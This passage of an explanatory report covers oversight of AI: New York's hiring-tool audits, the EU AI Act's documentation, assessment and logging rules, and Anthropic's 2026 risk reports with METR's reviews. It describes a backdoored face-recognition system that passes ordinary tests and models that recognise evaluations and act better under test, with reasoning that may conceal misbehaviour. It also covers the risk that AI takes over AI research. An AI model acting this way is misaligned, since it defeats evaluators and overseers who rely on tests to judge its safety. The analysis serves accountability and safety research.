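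The employer with the 0.75 impact ratio could keep using its software until someone brought a discrimination case, even if the audit were perfect. The DCWP refers discrimination claims to the city's Commission on Human Rights, and applicants can sue. At the federal level, Burrows warns, the Trump administration is attacking the legal protection against practices that put one group at an unjustified disadvantage, the kind of harm the impact ratio helps to detect. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), Illinois has directly prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026, through amendments to its Human Rights Act.

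## High-risk systems in the European Union: the technical file and the log

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, also covers hiring software and requires much more than New York's comparison of selection rates. The company that sells the software must document its design, data, tests and risks before the first sale, but the company also decides whether those documents are good enough.

For example, a vendor might sell a CV-screening tool that scores each application from 0 to 100 and ranks the applicants, and an employer might interview those at the top. The Act calls the vendor the provider and the employer the deployer, and places most of the duties on the provider. National Law Review (2026) lists employment among the areas where these duties will apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned.

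### Why the tool counts as high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists eight areas in which AI can be high-risk: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The employment entry covers software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates.

A vendor can claim an exemption if its software does only a minor task, such as converting CVs into a standard format. The exemption never applies to software that profiles people, which includes scoring how well an applicant suits a job. An employer therefore can't take a scoring tool outside the EU rules by giving its score less weight than the interview, although this is possible under New York's rules.

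A vendor that claims the exemption must register the software in a public EU database and keep a record of its reasoning for the authorities. The original Act also required a short public summary of that reasoning. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 (full text in Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026) removed the summary, so the public can still see which exemption the vendor claimed but not why the vendor thought it applied.

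### Managing the risks

Article 9 requires the vendor to run a risk management process from development until the tool is withdrawn. The vendor identifies foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, then estimates how serious they are in normal use and under misuse it could reasonably expect, such as an employer rejecting everyone who scores below 50 without opening a CV. Once the tool is on sale, the vendor updates this assessment with what it learns from monitoring.

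The vendor should first remove or reduce each risk through design, as far as technically feasible. If the tool marks down applicants with career breaks, for example, the vendor might retrain it. The vendor then adds controls for the remaining risks, such as sending unusual CVs to a recruiter, and gives employers information and training. If nobody tested the tool on CVs written in Polish, the vendor should state this in the instructions to employers.

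The vendor must also test the tool before sale against measures and thresholds it chose in advance. Suppose it decides that fewer than 1% of changes to a CV's layout should move the score by more than five points. By the rule of three, it would need about 300 independent tests without a score change that large to show this with 95% confidence.

Any risk that remains must be "acceptable", but the Act does not define an acceptable level for hiring software. One vendor could accept selecting women at 95% of the rate for men, and another could accept 80%. Each would have to justify its choice in the technical file, and an authority might later challenge it.

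### The technical file

Article 11 requires the vendor to prepare the file before the tool goes on sale and, as Hogan Lovells' *Technical documentation obligations for AI providers* notes, to keep it up to date. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page gives the minimum contents in nine items. For the CV tool, they might look like this:

| Item | What the vendor would write |
|---|---|
| 1. General description | Purpose, version, hardware, user interface, links to the employer's other software, and instructions |
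| 2. Development | Methods, design choices, architecture, computing resources, training data, human oversight, planned changes, tests and cybersecurity |
| 3. Operation and control | Accuracy overall and for particular groups, limitations, foreseeable side effects and sources of discrimination |
| 4. Performance measures | Why the chosen measures suit a tool that ranks applicants |
| 5. Risk management | The Article 9 process |
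| 6. Changes | Relevant changes made over the tool's life |
| 7. Standards | The official technical standards applied, or the vendor's own solutions where none were applied |
| 8. Declaration | A copy of the signed statement that the tool complies |
| 9. Monitoring | How the vendor will check performance after sale |

The second item is the longest and the most useful to a reviewer. In it, the vendor has to explain what it designed the tool to optimise. A tool trained to predict whom recruiters invited in the past will learn those recruiters' preferences, including any prejudice. One trained on employees' later performance has a different weakness, because its data leave out everyone the company rejected, just as loan repayment data leave out applicants the bank turned down.

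The same item covers where the training data came from and how the vendor selected, labelled and cleaned them. The vendor must include its test logs and reports, dated and signed by the people responsible, so an investigator can find out who accepted a poor result. The vendor must also report metrics for potentially discriminatory impact, although the Act does not prescribe a formula like New York's impact ratio.

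The fourth item requires the vendor to justify its measure of success. The tool might predict past invitations with 90% accuracy and still be poor at identifying who can do the job. New York's auditors don't have to consider whether the measure is appropriate.

The vendor describes the system's general logic, its main assumptions and the relevance of different parameters, along with any technical measures that help employers interpret the scores. It does not have to make a neural network fully understandable. A reviewer can learn a lot about the tool from the description without being able to explain why one applicant scored 61 and another 48.

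Small and medium-sized companies may provide the Annex IV information on a simplified form that the Commission must design, and the 2026 amendment extended this option to slightly larger companies. The form's design will determine how much detail reviewers lose.

### Bought-in models and sensitive data

Many vendors will build their tools on another company's language model and know little about how that company trained it. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and the amended Article 25 requires the vendor and its supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the vendor needs to comply. The 2026 guidance for American banks, by contrast, doesn't oblige the supplier to help.

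An employer can also become a provider unintentionally. If its staff set up a general chatbot to rank applicants, the employer takes on the provider's duties, including the technical file. The chatbot's developer must then supply documentation, disclose known faults and give access for testing. The developer can avoid this duty with a sentence in its terms clearly prohibiting customers from turning the product into a high-risk system, which leaves the employer to document a system it can't inspect.

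A vendor may need sensitive information such as ethnicity, health or religion to test whether its tool is biased, but European data protection law restricts the use of that information. The new Article 4a lets the vendor use it if it is strictly necessary and no other data, including artificial data, would be enough. The vendor must restrict access to the data and delete it once the bias has been corrected.

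This could help fill the kind of data gaps that weaken New York's audits. But one condition is that no other party may receive or access the sensitive data. On a strict reading, an outside auditor could not repeat the vendor's analysis on the original records and would have to rely on the vendor's results.

### Who assesses the file before sale

A conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements before it is sold in the EU. Under Annex VI, the vendor of the CV tool carries out three checks itself. It verifies that its quality management system, the procedures it uses to develop and maintain the tool, meets the Act's requirements. Then it examines the technical file to decide whether the tool complies. Finally, it confirms that it develops and monitors the tool as the file describes.

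These checks are sensible, but Annex VI does not require the person making them to be independent of the developers. The engineer who built the tool could check the file, and the sales director could approve it. American bank supervisors, by contrast, have long preferred validators with no stake in the outcome.

Annex VII instead uses a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products. Most notified bodies are private companies. Article 43 determines which procedure applies:

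| System | Assessment before sale |
|---|---|
| Annex III areas other than biometrics, including hiring, education and credit scoring | By the provider, under Annex VI |
| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied the official standards | By the provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometrics, if such standards are missing or only partly applied | By a notified body, under Annex VII |
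| AI in medical devices and certain other regulated products | Under the product's own law, often by a notified body |

In seven of the eight listed areas, the Act requires no outsider to read the file before sale. In the eighth, biometrics, the provider may eventually avoid outside review by following the standards. For biometric systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use, a public authority takes the place of the notified body.

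The amendment confirms that this outside review is narrow. It lists the types of system for which an organisation can seek designation as a notified body. The only Annex III systems on the list are biometric systems for remote identification, categorisation and emotion recognition, and there is no category for hiring tools.

### What a notified body may see

A company that makes face-recognition software for shops would send its file to a notified body of its choice. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII* page, the notified body's access grows in stages:

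1. The notified body examines the technical file. Where relevant and necessary, it also gets full access to the training, validation and test data, possibly through a remote connection.
2. It may ask the company for more evidence or more tests. If the company's tests don't satisfy it, the notified body must carry out adequate tests itself, as appropriate.
3. It can examine the model, including its parameters, only if this is necessary, all other reasonable means have proved insufficient, and it gives reasons for its request. Laws on intellectual property and trade secrets still apply.

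The second stage is a strength because an assessor who suspects that the software performs badly on older women's faces can collect new photographs and measure the error rate. FDA reviewers, by comparison, work mainly from the company's own study. The notified body can also refuse a certificate because of poor training data, and the company then has to retrain the system before it applies again.

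The third stage works for faults that show up in ordinary tests, but not for backdoors. If someone trained the software to accept any face next to a particular symbol, it would probably pass the tests, and the assessor would have no obvious reason to think they were insufficient. An assessor could argue that no amount of ordinary testing can rule out a hidden trigger, but it is unclear whether such a general argument would meet the requirements of Annex VII.

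The company must tell the notified body about any change that could affect compliance, and the notified body decides whether to do a new assessment. The notified body also audits the quality system periodically, may run more tests during those audits, and can visit the premises where the company develops the software. Most of these access rules, including the three stages, also apply when a notified body assesses high-risk AI in products such as medical devices.

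### Declaration, registration and records

After finishing its own assessment, the CV vendor signs an EU declaration of conformity. This short document identifies the tool, names the standards the vendor used and states that the vendor takes sole responsibility for it. The vendor then adds the CE marking, which is also used on toys and kettles. For software, the marking can be digital.

Before the sale, the vendor also enters the tool in the EU database. The entry includes the tool's purpose, a brief account of its inputs and operating logic, the instructions for use and a copy of the declaration, but not the technical file. A job applicant in Lisbon could look up the tool's purpose there but not its rejection rate for women, which an applicant in New York might find on the employer's website.

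The database also won't show which private companies use the tool, because only public authorities have to register their use. Public authorities must also assess the tool's likely effect on fundamental rights before they start using it. Private employers generally don't have to, but they must tell applicants that they use a high-risk system to make or support decisions about them.

The vendor must keep the technical file, the quality-system documents and the declaration for ten years after the tool goes on the market. If the vendor starts selling the tool in 2028 and a court asks in 2035 how it chose the training data, the court should still be able to find the answer in these documents.

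### What the authorities can demand later

The first outsider to read the CV vendor's file will probably be a market surveillance authority, a national regulator that checks products already on sale. Under Article 74, it can get full access to the documentation and the training, validation and test data where its work requires them. It can also demand the source code, but only if it needs the code to assess compliance, and only after checks based on the data and documents have failed or proved insufficient. If the tool does not comply with the rules, the authority can order the vendor to fix it or take it off the market.

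Under the original Act, a body that enforces discrimination law could also request the documents directly from the company. Since the amendment, it has to ask the market surveillance authority, which must obtain the documents if necessary and provide access without undue delay. If the documents aren't enough to determine whether the tool discriminates, the body can ask the authority to organise a technical test.

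If a tool's vendor also developed the underlying general-purpose model, the European Commission's AI Office, not a national regulator, supervises the tool. The AI Office can inspect premises, question staff, copy records, appoint outside auditors and order a company to explain its system. A company that refuses to cooperate may have to pay up to 5% of its average daily income each day until it complies.

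A provider that breaches the main duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the maximum is the lower of the two. If someone investigates breaches, these fines are a much stronger deterrent than New York's daily fines.

### What the log must record

The technical file describes the system, and the log records what it did. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The records must help people identify when the system creates a risk or has changed substantially, monitor it after sale, and supervise its everyday use.

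Suppose an applicant complains that the tool rejected her because she took two years off to care for a parent. To investigate, a reviewer would need to know:

- when the tool scored her, and which version of the model it used
- which CV it read, and whether it extracted her work history correctly
- her score, her rank and the employer's cut-off
- whether a recruiter saw the result, and whether the recruiter changed it

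With these records, the vendor could run the same CV through the same version, then again without the gap. If her score rose from 48 to 66 and the cut-off was 60, her complaint would have strong support.

Article 12 sets specific minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems. Their logs must show the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For hiring tools, the article sets only general aims, so the vendor of a CV-screening tool decides which events are relevant. A log that recorded only the time and the final score would be of little use to an applicant, and an authority that objected to it would have to argue that it fell short of those aims.

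The vendor and the employer must each keep the logs under their control for as long as suits the tool's purpose, and for at least six months unless other laws provide otherwise. Data protection law discourages them from keeping applicants' details for longer than necessary. Seven months after the tool rejects an applicant, the vendor may therefore have no record of the rejection, even if it still has thorough documentation of how it built the tool.

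Six months of logs may also be too little to detect bias at a small employer. Suppose the employer gets 20 applications a month, half from men and half from women, and the tool selects 30% of the men and 20% of the women. After six months, the gap is 10 percentage points with a 95% margin of error of about 15, so it could easily be chance. After three years, the same gap would have a margin of about 6 points and would be hard to dismiss as chance. An employer could delete names and still keep enough information to make this comparison, but the six-month minimum alone does not ensure that it will.

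### How a hash chain reveals changes

A log is weak evidence if the company that keeps it can edit it undetected. One remedy is a hash chain, in which a hash function computes a short code from each record and the code before it. Changing an old record therefore changes its code and every later one.

In a toy version, each record is the applicant's number followed by the score, so applicant 1 with a score of 62 becomes 162. Each new code is the last three digits of the sum of the record and 7 times the previous code. The chain starts from an agreed value, here 500.

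| Applicant | Score | Record | Calculation | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 162 | 7 × 500 + 162 = 3,662 | 662 |
| 2 | 38 | 238 | 7 × 662 + 238 = 4,872 | 872 |
| 3 | 71 | 371 | 7 × 872 + 371 = 6,475 | 475 |

Applicant 2 complains, and someone at the vendor changes the score from 38 to 58 to make the tool look fairer. The record becomes 258, and a reviewer who repeats the calculation gets 892 instead of the stored 872. If the forger also replaces the second code with 892, the third code no longer matches, because 7 × 892 + 371 = 6,615, which gives 615 instead of the stored 475.

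The forger could recalculate the third code as well, and then the whole chain would look consistent, so a hash chain on its own offers little protection against the company that runs it. The vendor therefore has to send the latest code regularly to somebody else, such as the employer or a time-stamping service. If the employer received the code 475 last week and the chain now has 615 in its place, someone has changed the log.

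The toy function is too simple for real use, because a forger could keep the final code at 475 by also changing the third record to 231. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which has 2^256 possible codes (a number with 78 digits). Nobody knows a practical way to find two different records with the same SHA-256 code.

A hash chain can't show that a record was true when the system wrote it, or that the system recorded every event. It also has to allow for the deletion of personal data. One solution is to store applicants' details separately and put only a hash of each record combined with a secret random value into the chain. The vendor can later delete the details and the random value without breaking the chain.

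Article 12 of the Act requires automatic recording but doesn't prescribe hash chains or any other way to protect the records from the company that holds them. A vendor might use storage that prevents overwriting, or send copies to its customers. It might also keep an ordinary file that its staff can edit, which an investigator would have good reason to distrust.

### The delay and the missing standards

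The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Parliament approved an amendment to delay them on 16 June 2026, and the Council approved it on 29 June (Council of the EU, 2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the systems listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

The lawmakers blamed the delay on late technical standards and on member states that had been slow to set up authorities and arrangements for assessment. Standards matter because the Act's requirements are broad. For example, it requires "appropriate" accuracy but doesn't specify how a CV vendor should measure it.

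The Commission asks European standards organisations to write the technical details. According to the European Ombudsman, the Commission then reviews each standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities must then presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements that the standard covers.

According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the standards organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, only EN 18286, on quality management, had official status, and the other standards were still in development. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July, and the Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its legal effect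 to 14 October.

EN 18286 covers the CV vendor's procedures for design, documentation and maintenance, but other standards cover risk management, logging and cybersecurity. A vendor could follow EN 18286 fully and still sell a biased tool. Makers of biometric systems also can't rely on it to assess their own systems, because self-assessment requires standards on the requirements for the system itself.

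The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reported on 27 November that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, wanted the Commission to make the drafting of these standards more open. Much of what counts as good evidence under the Act will depend on the technical committees that draft them. If committee members come mainly from companies that sell AI, applicants and trade unions may have little say in how much bias is acceptable.

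The slow preparations also affect notified bodies. The amendment lets organisations that already assess products such as medical devices assess the AI in them for now, but they must apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028. This should reduce the risk of a shortage when the product rules take effect that August. A shortage would not affect the CV vendor, which doesn't need a notified body.

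The delay will continue to affect which tools need a technical file long after the new dates have passed. A tool that is already on sale when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, and one lawful sale before then also exempts later copies of the same type and model. A vendor that launches its CV tool in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it for years without a technical file, while a competitor that launches in January 2028 needs one. Tools intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

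This exemption gives vendors a reason to avoid improving old tools. It is also unclear how much retraining counts as a significant change in design. If a vendor retrains the same network every month on new applications, the network's scores could drift far from the original's, but the vendor might argue that the design had not changed.

### Whether self-assessment is enough

The lawmakers defended self-assessment in the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose. They wrote that outside assessment should be limited at first because certifiers had experience mainly with product safety, and systems such as hiring tools posed different risks. The Commission had argued in its 2021 proposal that expertise in auditing AI was only beginning to develop, and that companies' own checks could work if strong enforcement followed.

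There is some merit in letting vendors assess their own systems. A certifier who knows how to test a lift may not know how to judge a system that ranks accountants. Outside review would also be slow for software that changes every few weeks, and its cost would fall hardest on small vendors. Signing the declaration gives a vendor some reason to be careful, because it can't later blame a certifier.

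Approval by a notified body does not guarantee that a system complies. The company chooses and pays the body, so this is a second-party review, and the reviewer has an incentive to be lenient. In 2010 French inspectors found that the manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse had been filling breast implants with unapproved industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified its quality system. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty under the rules of the time to make surprise visits or test devices, although they had to act on signs of a problem. The EU has since required unannounced audits for medical devices, but Annex VII of the AI Act mentions only periodic ones.

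In a joint opinion on the 2021 proposal, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor called instead for outside assessment of high-risk AI in general before sale. They had good reason. A vendor that assesses itself decides which risks to look for, how to measure them and how much risk is acceptable, so even an honest vendor can easily miss a fault that follows from its own assumptions.

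Strong enforcement after sale is also harder for hiring tools than for dangerous products. A person whose heater catches fire knows something went wrong, but a rejected applicant usually can't tell, which is partly why New York's reliance on complaints worked so badly. European authorities will have much better access to evidence, but only after they decide to open a file.

The case against self-assessment therefore seems stronger for hiring tools, at least until authorities start checking files without waiting for complaints. They could choose 50 entries a year at random from the EU database and examine the file and test data for each. This would cost much less than certifying every tool, and any vendor's file might be read by an outsider. The Commission can also extend notified-body review to the other seven areas without a new law, though it must first consider whether enough notified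 bodies have the staff and skills to do the work.

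## Company risk reports: Anthropic's February 2026 report and a release OpenAI shelved

Anthropic's risk reports, which cover catastrophic dangers from its Claude models, follow a policy that the company wrote and can rewrite, whereas a European vendor assessing its own hiring tool must at least cover the topics the law lists. Anthropic published its first report under the third version of this policy in February 2026. In May, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, published a review of one part of the report, agreeing with Anthropic's conclusion but finding the evidence for it inadequate.

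### Safety cases

A risk report resembles a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Operators in some dangerous industries have written safety cases for decades. In Britain, companies that run nuclear power stations must have one as a condition of their licence, and government inspectors challenge it. Aviation organisations also write them, for example before changing an air traffic control system.

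The author starts with a claim, such as "the reactor will cool safely if the main pumps fail", and divides it into sub-claims, such as that the backup pumps will start within 30 seconds, that they have their own power supply, and that the operators will notice if they stop. Each sub-claim needs evidence, such as test records for the pumps. The author should also state any remaining doubt, perhaps that nobody has tested the pumps in extreme heat.

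This layout lets a critic dispute a particular step and shows how doubts about the steps combine. If the claim needs all three sub-claims, and each has an independent 90% chance of being true, the chance that they are all true is 0.9³, or about 73%.

The standard criticism is that people who have to argue that a system is safe look for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has recommended that analysts try to show the system is unsafe instead. The best-known failure involved the Nimrod, a British military surveillance aircraft. BAE Systems led the work on a safety case for it between 2001 and 2005. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the safety case had missed the key dangers, partly because the people working on it assumed the aircraft was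 safe anyway.

In an earlier pilot, Anthropic explained that it chose the name "risk report" to emphasise that it was not arguing that it had achieved a level of risk set in advance. This is candid, but it leaves readers without an agreed standard for judging whether a risk is "very low".

### The claim about automated research

Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* runs to about 100 pages and covers four dangers: sabotage by AI models, automated research, known chemical and biological weapons, and new chemical and biological weapons. In the five pages on automated research, Anthropic worries that AI might take over most of the work of improving AI, which would sharply speed up progress. A government or company with a large lead could then gain dangerous power, or people could lose control of the AI systems. Anthropic's best guess is that this danger is the most likely of the four to transform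 the world.

It rated the current risk as very low. The argument concerns Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, and has four sub-claims:

- Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating AI research.
- AI research is a good early indicator for other fields, such as robotics or weapons development.
- The risk is low as long as full automation is not close.
- Anthropic's other models are less capable.

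The evidence is mostly about the first sub-claim.

| Evidence | Result | Support for the sub-claim |
|---|---|---|
| Hard programming problems from the SWE-bench Verified test | Solved about 21 of 45 on average | Some, though programming is only part of research |
| First internal set of research tasks | At or near the maximum on most tasks | None |
| Second internal set of research tasks | Scored 0.613, above the limit of 0.6 | None |
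| Survey of 16 technical staff | "None" believed that the model met the threshold | The main support |
| Trend in the models' improvement | Roughly steady for a year | Weak, because Anthropic had low confidence in it |

The first set of research tasks was saturated, meaning the model scored so near the top that a much better model would have scored about the same. The second set had a limit of 0.6, based on its designer's judgement. A score below that would have shown that Opus 4.6 fell short of an entry-level researcher. The model scored slightly higher, so the test could not be used to rule out that it had reached that level.

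A missed pass mark would have been a serious problem for IMVARIA's application to the FDA, whereas Anthropic could turn to other evidence. That was reasonable, since a model can do well on short research tasks and still be unable to do a researcher's job. But Anthropic's argument then depended mostly on the survey. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged on 10 February that ruling out this level of ability had become harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

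### What "<50%" can mean

Anthropic asked the 16 staff whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

Eleven people chose this answer at first, and five did not. Anthropic contacted the five again and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

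If all 16 employees had believed the chance was 45%, Anthropic would have published the same result as if they had all believed it was 1%, because both estimates fall under the "<50%" option. The average of their estimates could therefore be anywhere from 0% to just under 50%, and asking more people the same question would not narrow that range.

The rule of three doesn't support the result, because these were 16 opinions about one model. Even 16 independent tests without a failure would have left an upper limit of about 17% on the failure rate, which few people would call very low.

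In Anthropic's defence, a model that could replace one entry-level researcher might still be far from automating all AI research, and full automation would not make a catastrophe certain. If there were a 40% chance that the model could replace such a researcher, a 5% chance that this would lead to full automation before anyone responded, and a 10% chance that full automation would then end in catastrophe, the overall risk would be 0.4 × 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.2%. Anthropic could have argued this way, but it gave no estimates for the later steps and wrote that it had no consensus on how likely they were.

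The comments from staff were more informative than the count because they described specific weaknesses that someone could test for in the next model. Staff reported that Opus 4.6 could not manage a vague, week-long task by itself and did not know enough about the organisation to set priorities. They also thought it lacked taste and struggled to revise a plan when it received new information.

Staff also estimated that the model had increased their productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%, or twice the output. But in a randomised trial that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster when they had actually taken 19% longer. Although the tools have improved a lot since then, the trial is still a reason to be cautious about relying on users' impressions.

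### METR's grades

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published on 8 May 2026, assesses each main claim on three criteria. *Adequacy of information* is whether Anthropic explained its evidence clearly, *analytical rigour* is whether the reasoning supports the claim, and *agreement* is whether METR believes the claim based on evidence from any source, including its own.

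For the first two, METR can find the work sufficient, or find "significant" or "critical" issues. A significant issue creates real uncertainty about a claim without changing METR's view of the main conclusion, while a critical one would make METR significantly disagree with it. The updated version of the review has these grades:

| Anthropic's claim | Rigour | Information | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
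| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not graded | Uncertain |
| The risk of catastrophe is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
| The risk would also be very low if all developers had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Not graded | Agree |

Judging an argument's rigour separately from whether its conclusion is right is useful because a weak argument can have a true conclusion. With a single overall grade, METR would have had to either endorse the argument or suggest that Opus 4.6 was dangerous.

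METR's most serious complaint about the survey was that "<50%" covered a wide range. It also thought the wording might have encouraged low answers. An employee could easily infer which answer the company hoped for. The survey's title referred to ASL-4, a tier of stricter safeguards in Anthropic's policy, and the introduction told staff that their answers would help decide whether the model had reached it. The key question was in a table about abilities "we don't expect to see".

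The follow-up could also have skewed the result, because Anthropic contacted only the five people whose answers implied a higher risk. If some of them had misunderstood the question, some of the other eleven may have too, but nobody asked them. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though it received only summaries of the conversations. Even without pressure, checking only the unwelcome answers is an example of the bias that critics see in safety cases.

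METR objected that, in the rest of the argument, Anthropic did not explain why AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, such as biology or hacking. METR thought this was probably true, but wanted evidence, such as comparisons between AI and human experts in each field.

The other, more important objection is that Anthropic treated full automation as the point at which the danger begins, but progress could speed up dramatically before then. Suppose researchers spend 90% of their time writing code, running experiments and analysing results, and 10% choosing what to study. If AI did the first 90% almost instantly, the same researchers could finish up to ten times as many projects, given enough computing power. Research would still not be fully automated, because humans would be choosing what to study.

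### Evidence that arrived after release

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion from the evidence in the original report alone. Anthropic privately gave METR more material, including an analysis of how staff used the model and examples of its mistakes. This helped, but METR still did not think it was enough.

METR was later persuaded by its own test results for Opus 4.6 and by the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had substantially automated any dangerous field of research. The lack of reports is weaker evidence than the test results, since a company that had automated its research might keep quiet about it. Still, many people had tried the model on difficult work by then, and a dramatic new ability would have been hard to hide completely.

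None of this public experience existed when Anthropic decided to release the model.

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| Early February | Anthropic releases Opus 4.6 |
| 6 March | Anthropic shares a non-public supplement, and METR starts its official review |
| 25 March | METR sends Anthropic a draft list of disagreements |
| 14 April | METR sends a draft review |
| 27 April | METR sends two finished versions |
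| 8 May | METR publishes them |

Anthropic released the model with a *System Card* (2026) whose first logged corrections are dated 6 February, a month before METR started its review, so the review could not have delayed the release. The review was also partly out of date when it appeared, because Anthropic had since built Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that neither the February report nor the review covers. A bank's validators could recommend against using a model before the bank relied on it, whereas METR could only tell the public afterwards whether the company's reasons had been good.

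### The miscounted answer and other corrections

METR produced two versions because it expected Anthropic to correct the February report. In the original, METR listed the miscounting of one survey response as a significant issue. One of the five people Anthropic contacted again never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", but had counted them among those who did not think the model met the threshold. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people chose "<50%" after the follow-up and one gave no direct answer.

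The other expected correction was smaller. The survey question referred to "modest" improvements to the software around the model, but Anthropic left out that word when describing the result. This made the finding sound slightly stronger, because a model that needs major improvements to replace a researcher might not get them in three months.

The updated review assumes that Anthropic will correct both issues, so it omits them. METR recommends reading the original review, which is sensible because the updated one alone makes Anthropic's report look better than it was. Neither correction affects the main problem, because 15 answers of "<50%" are no more informative than 16.

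METR found the miscount through private correspondence. A reader of the public report could not have discovered it from the survey figures.

METR recommended that Anthropic's future surveys offer an answer such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or let people enter any percentage. It also recommended asking more people, using neutral wording, and describing how long each person had used the model and with what access. METR suggested tracking measures that might show sooner that progress is speeding up, such as how much computing power a given level of performance requires and how much the company spends on different parts of its research.

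The first recommendation would take almost no effort and would do the most good. If 16 people all chose "<1%", Anthropic would at least have evidence that its staff considered the risk very low, but it would still have to show that they were good at such forecasts.

### Models that recognise a test

METR had already reviewed a companion report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage the organisations that used it. The review, which appeared in March 2026, raised the problem of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Better surveys can't solve this problem. If the model behaves better when it recognises a test, the results will make it look safer than it is.

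Volkswagen's diesel cars had a much simpler version of this problem. Their software recognised the official emissions test and reduced pollution while the test was running. A language model may not be deliberately designed to do this, but training can still teach it to respond differently to situations that look artificial. Its test results can then be similarly misleading about how it behaves in ordinary use.

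By the rule of three, an auditor who runs 3,000 test conversations without a failure can put the failure rate below one in a thousand. But if the model recognised 2,900 of them as tests and might have behaved differently in real use, only the other 100 are good evidence, and the limit rises to 3 in 100. In practice the auditor may not know which conversations the model recognised, so they can't calculate the new limit reliably.

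METR disagreed with Anthropic mainly about how well the company's alignment assessment, a set of tests for harmful or unintended behaviour, could detect problems. METR thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the results. It also noted some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there might be more. It recommended investigating more deeply both evaluation awareness and whether a model's written reasoning could conceal misbehaviour.

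METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". As in the later review, it relied partly on public experience, and it would have been less confident if people had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Such evidence will be weaker for a model that a company uses only internally, because far fewer people will see what it does.

### The August report

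Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers models as of 15 July. It focuses mostly on Mythos 5 and on "Model 2", which Anthropic had no plans to release. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), staff used both heavily for programming and other work. Covering an unreleased model improves on reviews that begin with a product launch, since a model can cause harm inside the company that built it.

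Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Misalignment risk is the risk that a model acts against the intentions or values it should follow. Anthropic also rebuilt the argument around eight numbered claims, some with several sub-claims, and added a list of limitations, including the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than it believes.

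The new argument divides the risk into known faults, unknown faults that affect the model's behaviour broadly, and unknown faults that appear only in particular situations. For each kind, the expected harm is

chance that the fault exists × harm it would cause × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

and the total risk is the sum of the three. The formula is correct, but Anthropic filled it with phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely" instead of numbers. A reader can't multiply these to check whether the total deserves to be called low.

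In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts the formula but doubts that anyone can measure its terms. He also objects to the claim that safeguards are somewhat likely to limit the harm from an unknown fault that affects the model broadly. If such a fault existed, the company would already have missed it, so its other safeguards would probably be less reliable than it thought. He is right that the terms are connected, so multiplying them as if they were independent would understate the risk.

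Mowshowitz makes a similar objection to Anthropic's list of eight ways a misaligned model might cause a catastrophe. The company chose the eight and then argued that it had dealt with each. Success against dangers the company already had in mind is weak evidence about other dangers, much as a model's accuracy on its training data is weak evidence about new cases. The report also includes Claude's review of the argument, which may catch errors but is hardly independent.

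Anthropic reported that Claude was now writing a large majority of the code added to the company's products. It judged that this had made research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The threshold in Anthropic's policy is a doubling of the pace of AI progress because of automation, which the company describes as an early warning of much faster progress later. This threshold addresses METR's objection that progress could speed up before full automation.

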